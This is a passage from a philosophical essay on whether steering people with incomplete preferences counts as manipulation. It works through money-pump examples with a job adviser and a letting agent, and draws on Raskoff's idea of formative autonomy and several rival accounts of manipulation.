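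Ignorance is the hardest explanation to rule out, because people can be ignorant of their own tastes. Telling the job-seeker everything about both contracts would remove any doubt about the jobs. If she still switched, she might have no ranking, or she might have one that she would discover only after living on the smaller salary for a few months.

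## When a series of steered choices leaves someone worse off

When the adviser steers a single choice, the job-seeker doesn't end up with a job she likes less than the other. A series of choices can leave her worse off. If he gets her to swap back and forth between jobs A and B and adds a small charge to one of the swaps, she can end up with a contract she likes less than the one she started with, even though no swap went against her preferences.

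The single-souring pump leaves someone worse off through two swaps, from job A to job B and then to A−. The adviser can't rely on it to collect a charge, because she may stop after the first swap. He is more likely to succeed if he can make more offers and influence her response to each.

### What the charges add up to

Suppose the adviser has a list of contracts that begins A, B, A−, B−, A−−, B−−, where each minus sign stands for a 0.3-point charge that goes to his agency. The job-seeker starts with A. Each time, the adviser offers to swap the contract she holds for the next one on the list, and he repeats the offer if she refuses. He makes 20 offers in all.

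She never prefers keeping her current contract to making the next swap. When she moves from a version of job A to a version of job B with the same charges, the new contract's score minus the old one's runs from −0.8 to +0.8, as it does for the original jobs. When she moves from a version of job B to a version of job A with one more charge, the difference runs from −1.1 to +0.5. Both comparisons are gaps, however many charges she has already collected.

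Every second swap adds a charge, so the number of charges is half the number of swaps, rounded down. If she accepts each offer with probability 0.5, independently of the others, she makes 10 swaps on average, and half of that is 5. Rounding down removes half a charge whenever the number of swaps is odd. This happens half the time, so the average is 5 − 0.25 = 4.75 charges. If steering raises the probability to 0.9, she makes 18 swaps on average. The number is odd slightly less than half the time, and the average comes to about 9 − 0.25 = 8.75 charges. For n offers and a probability p of accepting each one, the formula is:

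Expected charges = np/2 − (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/4

| Chance of accepting each offer | Average charges over 2 offers | Average charges over 20 offers | Average points lost over 20 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 5.75 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.75 | 2.6 |

Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 more than triples the adviser's takings over two offers but doesn't quite double them over twenty. In a long series, repetition accounts for much of the takings. Someone who settles each of twenty offers by tossing a coin has about a 98 per cent chance of incurring at least three charges, which leaves her with a contract she likes less than either original job. The chance that the adviser collects nothing is about one in 50,000.

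A probability of 0.9 also assumes very effective steering. If the average nudge is as weak as Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate suggests, it would raise a 50 per cent chance to roughly 52 per cent, adding about a fifth of a charge over 20 offers. People also may not decide on each offer independently. If half of the agency's clients accepted every offer and half refused every offer, the average would be 5 charges, but half the clients would pay 10 and the rest would pay none.

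The job-seeker's preferences never force her to pay. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes an agent whose preferences can't force it to take a sure loss from one that never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In this series she meets the first, weaker condition but may fail the second, so the adviser may be able to steer her into a sure loss or away from a sure gain.

She could also protect herself by refusing every swap. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves by keeping what they have unless someone offers them something unambiguously better. They would then show the endowment effect, asking more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Mandler regards this as a consequence of rationality, though behavioural economists often regard it as irrational.

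A job-seeker who follows this policy pays no charges, but she would also refuse to exchange job A for job B even when she could then exchange job B for job A with a bonus. The policy also gives power to whoever decides which job she holds first, because an adviser who wants her in job A only has to give her that contract before she sees the other one.

### Using a fault and causing one

Suppose the adviser shows her the whole list in advance and she still accepts most of the swaps. Whether he has made her less coherent depends partly on whether she was coherent before he arrived.

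If rationality requires Completeness, she was already irrational before the 20 offers. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone with irrational preferences violates a requirement of rationality at every moment she has them. Gustafsson also holds that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether a person is rational can't depend on which situation she happens to face. On this view, the offers make her poorer but no less rational. For Noggle, a manipulator tries to move someone further from an ideal, whereas this adviser uses a fault in her preferences without changing it.

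He also needs that fault to last, because she would refuse to exchange job A for job B if she settled on a weight of 0.6 for income. Suppose she decides to spend an evening working out how much income matters to her, and he talks her out of it to keep her undecided. Her preferences are then as coherent as before, but less coherent than they might have been without him. If gaps are a fault, then unlike an adviser who only steers her swaps, he makes her less coherent, just as someone who hides a patient's medicine harms the patient even if he gets no sicker.

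On Yan's view, neither of them causes incoherence. Each swap is between contracts she doesn't rank, so accepting is no less rational than refusing, and a series of such choices is no less rational than the individual choices. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* acknowledges, however, that most of us would advise someone in a similar position to choose one of the two options and stick with it. An adviser is supposed to give such advice. If he instead steers her into swaps to collect charges, he fails her as an adviser even if her attitudes remain coherent.

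There are also intermediate views, on which gaps are coherent but people who have them should follow a rule when choosing. Gustafsson uses the precaution principle as a step towards Completeness, but someone could accept the principle without accepting Completeness, for example by denying that a merely possible loss reveals a fault in a person's preferences. If such a rule is binding, the adviser has led her to break it, though which swap breaks it depends on the rule.

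In the two-offer pump, the precaution principle forbids the first swap. The longer series needs Gustafsson's wider rule, precautionary backward induction, which forbids an option with a possible downside and no possible upside. At the last offer, she may accept or refuse. At the offer before it, if she still holds job A, refusing can leave her with job A or job B, while accepting can leave her with job B or A−. Accepting therefore risks a charge and gains nothing. The same reasoning applies at every earlier offer, so every swap she accepts before the last offer breaks the rule, including the first, which is free. Raising her chance of accepting each offer from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average number of breaches from 9.5 to 17.1.

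Under Thornley's rule, she may exchange job A for job B. The second swap breaks the rule because A− is worse than job A, which she has given up. After that she can no longer comply, because at the next offer she must either keep A− or take B−, and each is worse than something she has already turned down.

**Settling the weights as she goes.** *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* proposes that when an act's outcome is indeterminate, rational people resolve the indeterminacy arbitrarily, but their choice then constrains later ones. We can extend this idea to unsettled weights. If she takes job B over job A, she has in effect settled on a weight of 0.5 or less for income. Taking A− over job B requires a weight of at least 0.5375, so the second swap again breaks the rule. This rule is stricter than looking back, which would let her return to job A if there were no charge. Under this rule, she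 could return without charge only if she had settled on a weight of exactly 0.5.

Yan notes that people who think hard choices are vague might also say that the rationality of each swap is indeterminate, but that the series is determinately irrational because no single way of making "better" precise supports every swap. Yan replies that this view is hard to defend because it separates the rationality of a series from that of its steps.

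The adviser's steering matters most when there are only two offers. If the precaution principle is binding, raising her chance of accepting from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of a breach by the same amount. If looking back is required, the chance of a breach rises from 0.25 to 0.81. With 20 offers, she would almost certainly break either rule just by tossing a coin each time, and steering would only make her loss larger.

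Noggle distinguishes manipulation from what he calls manoeuvring. The philosopher Joel Rudinow had described manipulation as getting someone into a situation where her options are very limited, but Noggle hesitates to call this manipulation because it changes the victim's circumstances and not the victim herself. He compares manoeuvring to herding cattle and manipulation to riding a horse. The adviser's list of offers is more like herding, and by itself it brings in 4.75 of the 8.75 charges from a client who tosses coins. Only the remaining 4 come from the adviser's influence on how she responds.

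All these breaches are in her choices. Her preferences are the same after the twentieth offer as before the first, so an adviser who causes a breach hasn't made them less coherent. To count him as a manipulator, we would have to widen the coherence standard to also cover the fit between a person's choices and her preferences. That seems a natural change for anyone who accepts one of these rules, since the adviser's plan depends on her breaking it. He can't collect a charge unless she makes both swaps, whichever of them is the breach.

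### Hiding the later offers

So far the job-seeker has known what was coming, which *Money-Pump Arguments* requires before a loss can count against someone's preferences.

Suppose the adviser hides the list. He offers job B in exchange for job A, and she accepts, believing this is the only offer. A week later he offers A−. She doesn't rank it against job B, so she accepts again. Her first swap doesn't violate the precaution principle, which applies only to people who know what choices they face. Yan's Comparative Money Pump Principle has a similar limit.

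A strict look-back rule is an exception. It forbids her to take something worse than what she gave up, and she remembers job A when the adviser offers A−. She could comply by keeping job B. But it is hard to blame her much for the loss, since she gave up job A without knowing that a charge would follow.

The fault in her choices therefore mostly disappears, but the adviser has manipulated her beliefs by leaving out something relevant, like the charity in Noggle's example that didn't mention its salaries. He has no doubt that the later offers are relevant, because he is hiding them so that she won't take them into account. Whether he manipulated her doesn't depend on whether gaps are rational or on which rule governs a series, though whether he caused a breach does.

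A coherence standard on its own gives an odd result here, even when we widen it to cover choices. If the precaution principle is binding, an adviser who announces all 20 offers and then steers her leads her to break a requirement of rationality, while an adviser who hides the offers does not. By that standard the honest adviser does worse, although the other one has taken away her best chance of protecting herself. Only the ideal for belief correctly ranks the adviser who hides the offers as worse.

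Hiding the list also works less well as the series goes on. In a note, *Money-Pump Arguments* reports Briggs's suggestion that the important question is whether the exploiter's behaviour matches the victim's expectations, not whether he knows something she doesn't. After four or five offers, the job-seeker should expect another. If she keeps swapping, she is in much the same position as someone who has seen the list.

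The adviser can avoid this by telling her each time that the current offer is the last. Precautionary backward induction permits either choice at a last offer, so if she believes him, she can accept every swap without breaking the rule. She could then pay as much as someone who knew the whole list. But he has to lie to her up to 19 times, and she would need to be very trusting to believe him after the first few.

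### Closing three gaps into a cycle

In all these cases, the adviser doesn't change the person's preferences. A clearer case of induced incoherence is when someone fills several gaps in a person's preferences in ways that are inconsistent with each other.

Having taken a job, she now needs somewhere to live, and a letting agent shows her three flats. She scores them as follows:

| Flat | Size | Light | Quiet |
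|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

She accepts every way of weighting the three criteria. Call the weights s, l and q, which add up to 1. The differences in overall score are then:

- A minus B: 2s − l − q = 3s − 1
- B minus C: 2l − s − q = 3l − 1
- C minus A: 2q − s − l = 3q − 1

Flat A is better than flat B if size has a weight of more than a third, and worse if it has less. The other two comparisons work the same way, one depending on the weight of light and the other on the weight of quiet. She accepts weights above and below a third for every criterion, so she cannot rank any two of the flats.

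The agent first gets her to prefer flat A to flat B, perhaps by talking about how much room A has. This is coherent, since any weight above a third for size supports it. He then gets her to prefer flat B to flat C by talking about the light. The two preferences are coherent together, since weights of 0.4 for size, 0.4 for light and 0.2 for quiet give flats A, B and C scores of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. But they also commit her to ranking flat A above flat C. If size and light each have a weight above a third, quiet has less than a third, and that makes flat A better than flat C.

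If the agent now gets her to prefer flat C to flat A by talking about noise, and she keeps her other two preferences, her preferences form a cycle. To support all three, each weight would have to be more than a third, so the weights would add up to more than 1. She could coherently have acquired any one or two of these preferences. Coming to prefer what one has chosen can therefore be coherent each time and still produce an incoherent set of preferences.

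He hasn't told her anything false about the flats. For each pair, he has only drawn her attention to the criterion on which his favoured flat leads by two points. If she instead preferred whichever flat was better on at least two of the three criteria, she would have the opposite cycle, preferring flat B to A, C to B, and A to C. Gustafsson reports that May (1954) used a person who compares options this way as an example in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*. May argued that utility theory can't represent many people's actual preferences, because it requires them to be transitive.

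A cycle is worse for her than the gaps in her preferences that it replaced. The agent no longer has to steer each swap, because she prefers the next flat to the one she has. Even if she looks ahead, he can use a forcing pump like the dean's and ask for the money first. When all three flats are available, she prefers another to whichever one she takes. Yan's defence doesn't help her, because it concerns choices between options that a person doesn't rank, and she now ranks every pair.

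Even people who think that gaps are a fault can agree that he has made things worse. On their view, she was already incoherent, and he replaced three missing preferences with a cycle. The cycle is worse because she can't repair it without giving up a preference, whereas she could have filled the gaps and kept every preference she had.

Some philosophers would question whether a cycle must be a fault. *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice* (Herlitz 2020) shows how hard comparisons, which it groups under the name "nondeterminacy", can generate cyclical rankings. If our reasons can run in a circle, then "better than" may not be transitive, and a person with cyclic preferences might be responding correctly. This does not defend the cycle in the case of the flats, because every weighting she accepts gives a transitive ranking. *Nondeterminacy and reasonable choice* (Herlitz 2022) finds that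 some strategies for making hard choices violate acyclicity, so people may end up in a cycle without an agent's help.

Producing this cycle on purpose would take some skill. If the job-seeker changes her preferences by changing her weights, the talk about noise will make her reverse one of her earlier preferences, which is a coherent change of mind. So the agent has to give her the last preference while she keeps the other two. That is easier if she considers each pair on a different day and never compares all three flats.

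Steering someone's choices would not by itself make her preferences circular. Suppose she picks flat A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday, but still ranks none of them above another. Her choices run in a circle, but her preferences are just as incomplete as before.

It also matters whether one agent or several fill the gaps in her preferences. Three agents who don't know of one another could each show her a different pair of flats and talk up one of them. She would end up with the same cycle, but none of the agents would have aimed at it or relied on it. If manipulation depends on an agent's aims, none of them would have manipulated her.

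The table gives the verdicts on each case. The middle column covers views on which gaps in someone's preferences are coherent but a rule governs series of choices.

| What the influencer does | If gaps are a fault | If a rule governs series | If Yan is right | Wrong about belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers one swap and stops | Uses a fault | No breach | No fault | No |
| Steers a series she knows about | Uses a fault | Causes a breach, at the first swap (precaution) or the second (looking back) | No fault | No |
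| Steers a series he hides | Uses a fault | No breach of precaution while she expects no more offers; a strict look-back rule is broken at the second swap | No fault | Yes, by omission |
| Says that every offer is the last | Uses a fault | As above, for as long as she believes him | No fault | Yes, by lying |
| Talks her out of settling her weights | Keeps a fault in place | No breach | No fault | Only if he misleads her |
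| Closes three gaps in a consistent order | Removes a fault | No breach | No fault | Only if he misleads her |
| Closes three gaps into a cycle | Replaces a fault with a worse one | Causes incoherence | Causes incoherence | Only if he misleads her |
| Closes one of those gaps, unaware of two others doing the same | Contributes to a worse fault without aiming at it | Contributes to incoherence without aiming at it | Contributes to incoherence without aiming at it | Only if he misleads her |

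## What a coherence standard leaves out: settling one's own preferences

An adviser who steers a person once between options she cannot rank, and then stops, leaves her preferences as coherent as they were. She may still feel that he took something from her. Before she met him, it was up to her how much income and free time would matter in her life. Now she has a job that suits one answer to that question, though she never answered it herself.

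### Formative autonomy

Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and hard choices*, argues that this complaint is about autonomy. The usual defence of nudges is that they help people get what they already prefer and leave every option open. Suppose a restaurant's standard menu lists only healthy dishes, and diners can ask for a second menu with the rest. This helps a diner, Alex, if she prefers oatmeal to pancakes but tends to give in to temptation. On this view, a nudge can infringe her autonomy only by leading her to something she likes less or by removing options.

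But the picture assumes that Alex has a complete ranking. If she has never settled how to trade health against taste, the menu can't help her get the breakfast she prefers or lead her away from it. Raskoff argues that before she chooses, she has to decide how much each consideration matters to her, and so form the preference she will act on. Raskoff calls this self-direction formative autonomy. It differs from decisional autonomy, which is choosing what one most prefers from a decent range of options. The job-seeker would exercise formative autonomy if she went from accepting every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 to accepting only some of them.

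Raskoff is concerned with "momentous" choices, hard choices that will also shape a person's life or the kind of person she is, such as whether to continue chemotherapy that probably won't work, whether to donate a kidney, and which career to pursue. Alex's choice at breakfast isn't momentous, so Alex's formative autonomy doesn't need protection there.

In the main example, a student can't rank a career in medicine against one in philosophy. When she sees her academic adviser, he has already registered her for next year's pre-medical courses. He gives her leaflets about the entrance exam. When she mentions that she loves philosophy, he says she is free to cancel her registration and give up medicine. He is relying on people's tendency to stay with a default and to avoid whatever looks like a loss.

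Raskoff describes two ways such a nudge toward a career in law can violate a student's formative autonomy. The student may drift into law, becoming a lawyer because it is the path of least resistance and never settling what she prefers. Or she may drift and then adapt, coming to prefer law only because it is now her life. Raskoff thinks adapting is arguably the greater loss, because something outside the student has then settled her preferences for her.

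A coherence standard doesn't rank these outcomes in the same way. A student who drifts keeps her preferences. One who adapts is also coherent, and if rationality requires Completeness, she is more coherent than before. Raskoff's ranking is most convincing if the adviser was trying to shape her later preferences. Many people come to like their work by doing it, and years of legal practice would have shaped this student's preferences even if nobody had steered her. An adviser who only wants her to register has chosen the life that will shape her preferences, which is less than choosing the preferences themselves.

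Defenders of nudges often reply that people with strong preferences resist them. Halpern and colleagues tested defaults on advance directives, the forms on which seriously ill patients record what care they want if they can no longer decide. Patients chose comfort care more often when it was the default, and the same was true of life-extending care. None of them changed their answers after learning about the defaults. Gorin and colleagues concluded that nudges are justified when patients have no settled preference. Raskoff draws the opposite conclusion, because these patients still have preferences to settle. That nobody switched is also only weak evidence that the patients endorsed their answers. A patient who cannot rank the options has no preference for switching, so she may leave the form as it is, whichever default she was given.

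In *Abortion Restrictions and Formative Autonomy*, Raskoff (2024) argues that people need time before a momentous choice not only to find out what they want. The essay starts from a Texas law that banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Under this law, some women had to decide what to do at the same appointment where they learned they were pregnant. A woman with a preference gap has no current preference to discover. She might try to predict her future preference, but Raskoff thinks that even an easy prediction can miss the point of having time to decide.

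The evidence comes from a study of nearly 1,000 women who had sought abortions. Five years later, 95 per cent of those who had one did not regret it. Raskoff reports the same figure for women whom clinics had turned away. A woman could therefore predict that she will probably be content either way, but she would still need time to decide. The study is only indirect evidence about preference gaps, since these women had sought an abortion, and not regretting an outcome is weaker than preferring it.

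Raskoff then imagines a computer program that always correctly predicts what a woman would choose after enough thought. If she followed its advice, she still wouldn't be choosing for herself. And if the gap in her preferences could close in more than one way, the program may have no definite answer to predict.

### Committing and drifting

Raskoff takes the idea of drifting from Chang, who contrasts it with committing. In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from outside a person's will, from reasons that exist because the person has put her will behind something. Suppose a student's given reasons for law and for philosophy are on a par. If she commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she gains a new reason to pursue it and may then have most reason overall to become a philosopher. Another student in the same position could commit to the financial security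 of law and have most reason to become a lawyer.

A commitment of this kind is not a promise, since nobody else has to accept it. It also differs from the resolute choice that some philosophers recommend as a defence against money pumps, because it need not depend on what she did in the past and she can undo it the next moment.

In Chang's terms, a student drifts if she chooses law intentionally but doesn't stand behind anything about it. She might choose it because it is safe or will please her parents. Chang thinks drifting is as rational as committing, because the student's given reasons are on a par and she acts against none of them.

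Raskoff holds that the rational and autonomous response to a hard choice is to settle one's preference before choosing. If Chang is right, an adviser who gets the student to drift hasn't made her less rational. The complaint against him must then rest on autonomy alone, which a coherence standard can't test for.

It is also unclear how anyone settles a preference. Raskoff asks what the student should think about while deciding, if nothing favours one commitment over another. David Schmidtz's work suggests that she could consult her higher-order preferences, such as a wish for goals that feel worth pursuing, and ask which career preference would serve them better. Laura Ekstrom thinks she should choose the preference that best fits her "true self", meaning her long-standing preferences that support one another. Raskoff suggests that a person could use both methods and fall back on a bare commitment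 if still undecided.

If Ekstrom is right and the student's long-standing preferences fit philosophy better, an adviser who steers her into preferring law leaves her with preferences that fit together less well. That steering could violate a broad enough coherence standard. On Chang's view, a preference for law would be as coherent as a preference for philosophy.

Only the student can commit herself to law. The adviser can get her to drift into it, and practising law can lead her to adapt to it, but in neither case has she put her will behind it. But suppose he describes courtroom work so vividly that she commits to it on the spot. She has settled her preference by her own act, though he chose what she was thinking about when she did. All advice does this to some degree, and Raskoff gives no test for how much is too much. On Raskoff's account, a good adviser listens and encourages the student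 to take her time. Much ordinary persuasion falls between that and registering her for courses before they have met.

### Other accounts of the adviser who favours law

Suppose the academic adviser wants the student to go into law. He registers her for the law track before they meet and tells her that she can give up law for philosophy if she likes. He says nothing false, and she stays on the track while still ranking neither career above the other. By the coherence standard, he hasn't manipulated her desires. Other accounts of manipulation use different criteria.

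One question is whether his influence follows the reasons she has. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks this person manipulated you, even though you had good reasons for what you came to believe, because he cared about those reasons only for their effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gorin's later definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The law default fits this definition, since being registered for law is no reason to become a lawyer.

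The encyclopedia also describes two stricter accounts. Jason Hanna holds that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, by trying to get her to act against them or to do what they support for the wrong reason. The student has good reason to become a lawyer, so only the part about wrong reasons could apply to her. She stays on the law track because she is already on it. The default has led her to respond less well to her reasons if she would otherwise have worked out what she cares about, but not if she would have tossed a coin.

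These accounts depend on a view of what counts as a reason. In a hard choice, they need only the claim that a default is not a reason for either career, not a view about which career is better for the student. Hanna's account comes closest to needing a view about what is good for the student, because he judges mistakes by an objective standard.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition requires no view about what is good for her. The student knows that she is registered for law, but she may not realise that being registered makes her more likely to stay, even if only slightly. The adviser could avoid the charge of manipulation by telling her. A student who preferred philosophy could use that warning to correct for the default. But this student prefers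 neither subject, so she may hear the warning, find nothing wrong with law and stay.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation is often open. In one example, Zaire, who works in online marketing, has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear but begins to doubt her decision anyway. Klenk also finds it odd that, if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would not be manipulating him if the buyer happened to notice. Whether the salesman had manipulated him would then depend partly on luck.

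Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. An adviser who sincerely believes that law would suit the student still meets this definition if he relies on the default, because the default reveals no reasons for choosing law. The definition doesn't depend on a view of what is good for her, and Klenk leaves open whether careless influence is wrong. But it covers only reasons for the option the influencer favours. In a hard choice there are good reasons on both sides, so an adviser who carefully explains every real attraction of law and never mentions philosophy seems not to count as manipulative.

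It may be a mistake to look for a definition of manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, argues that a definition in terms of bypassing reason would cover far too much, including smiling at a clerk or dressing smartly for a job interview. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, so cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees. The main idea is that the influencer operates someone like a mechanism. The resemblance is stronger if the influencer exploits a psychological vulnerability, or if the influence isn't transparent, has effects the target doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation.

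The adviser exploits the student's tendency to stay with a default, and students don't expect an adviser to register them for a career before asking. But the student doesn't mind becoming a lawyer, so the gap in her preferences makes the case less like a clear example of manipulation. Cohen's list refers to what the target wants and doesn't require an independent view of what is good for her. It also leaves open whether the steering is wrong, because Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

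The table shows what happens if the adviser explains that people tend to stay with a default, or if he drops the default and describes only the real merits of law.

| Account | He relies on the default without comment | He explains the effect of the default but still uses it | He describes only the real merits of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of desires | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
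| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Only if he cares about the reasons just for their effect |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulative if she couldn't easily notice the effect | Not manipulative | Not if she can easily see that he favours law |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not if he cares about showing her real reasons |
| Cluster view (Cohen) | Fairly close to a clear case | Less close | Less close |

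### When some order is unavoidable

The adviser has a defence that suits hard choices especially well. The registration system needs a default, and he has to mention one career first. Whichever he picks, she gets a career she likes no less than the other. If he can't avoid steering her toward one career, and neither is worse for her, she seems to have nothing to complain about.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones deliberately bumps into his rival on a crowded subway, making him late for an interview. Accidental bumps are unavoidable there, but that doesn't justify a deliberate one. The example shows why the unavoidability of influence doesn't justify deliberate steering, but it doesn't address the point that neither career is worse, because Jones's rival is left worse off by being late.

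Suppose instead that Jones bumps a tourist off the train at the museum, when she couldn't rank the museum against the park at the next stop. She ends up somewhere she likes no less, but she can still object that it wasn't his decision to make. Part of her objection may be that he pushed her, which the adviser hasn't done to anyone. So the subway case shows that steering someone isn't excused just because they end up with something they like no less, but it doesn't show what is wrong with steering someone who can't rank their options. Formative autonomy offers an explanation of that wrong.

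The adviser also has more freedom than his defence suggests. Even if the system needs a default, he could choose it by tossing a coin rather than for its effect. The student might still drift, but he wouldn't have steered her towards law. Or he could ask her to write down what she wants from a career before he registers her for anything, which would also make her less likely to drift. Raskoff gives a similar reply to the claim that influence is inevitable. Even if we have to present options somehow, we can still ask whether a particular way of doing so helps people settle their preferences or makes it harder.

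Raskoff argues that by drifting, the student loses the chance to decide for herself what matters to her. Raskoff doesn't claim that drifting must leave her worse off, and neither career is worse for her. Renzo makes a related point about manipulation for someone's own good. Even a manipulator who wants only the other person's happiness imposes that end on them and doesn't leave them free to choose which ends to pursue.

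Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains what is wrong with manipulation, because a manipulator usually leaves his target to make her own choice. The student makes her own choice and could cancel her registration at any time, so the adviser has respected her decisional autonomy. He still may not have respected her formative autonomy, since she can choose law without settling what she prefers.

Other considerations can outweigh formative autonomy. Raskoff accepts that a nudge may be justified overall if it does enough for a person's interests or for society. The adviser can't appeal to the student's interests if the careers really are on a par, and an agency's commission would not be a good enough reason for the nudge.

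### Keep the standard, add to it or replace it

Someone who likes the coherence standard can keep it and accept that it doesn't cover steering of this kind. It is still a clear test, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much income or intellectual excitement should matter. On that standard, though, an adviser who quietly registers students for law, and collects a payment for each one, never manipulates their desires. We could still criticise him for hiding the payment or for failing to do his job. But if he disclosed the payment and the students drifted into law anyway, the standard would not capture what Raskoff objects to.

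Another option is to replace the coherence standard with one of the other accounts. Each gives grounds for objecting to the silent default, but each has a weakness. If manipulation has to be hidden, the adviser can avoid the charge by announcing what he is doing. Klenk's test seems to allow him to give a one-sided talk. Cohen's view often makes manipulation a matter of degree when people want a yes-or-no answer. An account based on reasons needs a criterion for what counts as a reason.

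Replacing the coherence standard would also weaken the objection to the letting agent who talked a client into circular preferences about three flats. He told her only true and relevant things about each pair, so he might pass Klenk's test at every step. The easiest way to see what he did wrong is to look at how her preferences fit together.

The remaining option is to keep the coherence standard and add a rule about who may settle a gap in someone's preferences. For choices that will shape her life, the rule could forbid others to try to settle her preference for her, or to get her to choose before she has settled it, unless she has asked them to. This would prohibit the adviser's use of the default even if he announced it, but would allow a friend to remind her of something relevant and leave her to think.

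The rule is less precise than the coherence standard, because someone has to draw the line between advising a person and settling the matter for her. It also needs its own justification. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, and a right to settle one's own preferences could be such a right. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of Gibert's view generally, we need independent reasons to believe that such a right exists. Even so, the added rule seems to have smaller drawbacks than the alternatives, since it covers the student's complaint and keeps the objection to the letting agent.

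The rule is neutral between law and philosophy, and between income and free time, but it assumes that a person should weigh the values involved herself. Not everyone accepts this, since some people are content to let circumstances decide and others think that parents should choose their children's careers.

Raskoff suggests accommodating some of these people by protecting the opportunity to settle one's preferences without insisting that anyone use it. A mother may have good reason not to decide in advance which of her two children she would save if she could save only one. By the same reasoning, a daughter could ask her parents to choose her career. But they would need her permission, and a strict believer in parental authority would deny that they need it.

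This is a limited departure from neutrality, and many supporters of the coherence standard already accept it. They wanted to identify manipulation without deciding how other people should live, and a natural reason is that people should decide for themselves how to live.

It is harder to stay neutral about which choices are important enough for the rule to apply. Raskoff treats breakfast as trivial and a career as momentous, but according to *Hard Choices*, a person can shape who she is even by committing to a hairstyle. An adviser who decides for the student which choices are important is judging what should matter to her. He could avoid that by asking whether she wants to work out the choice for herself.
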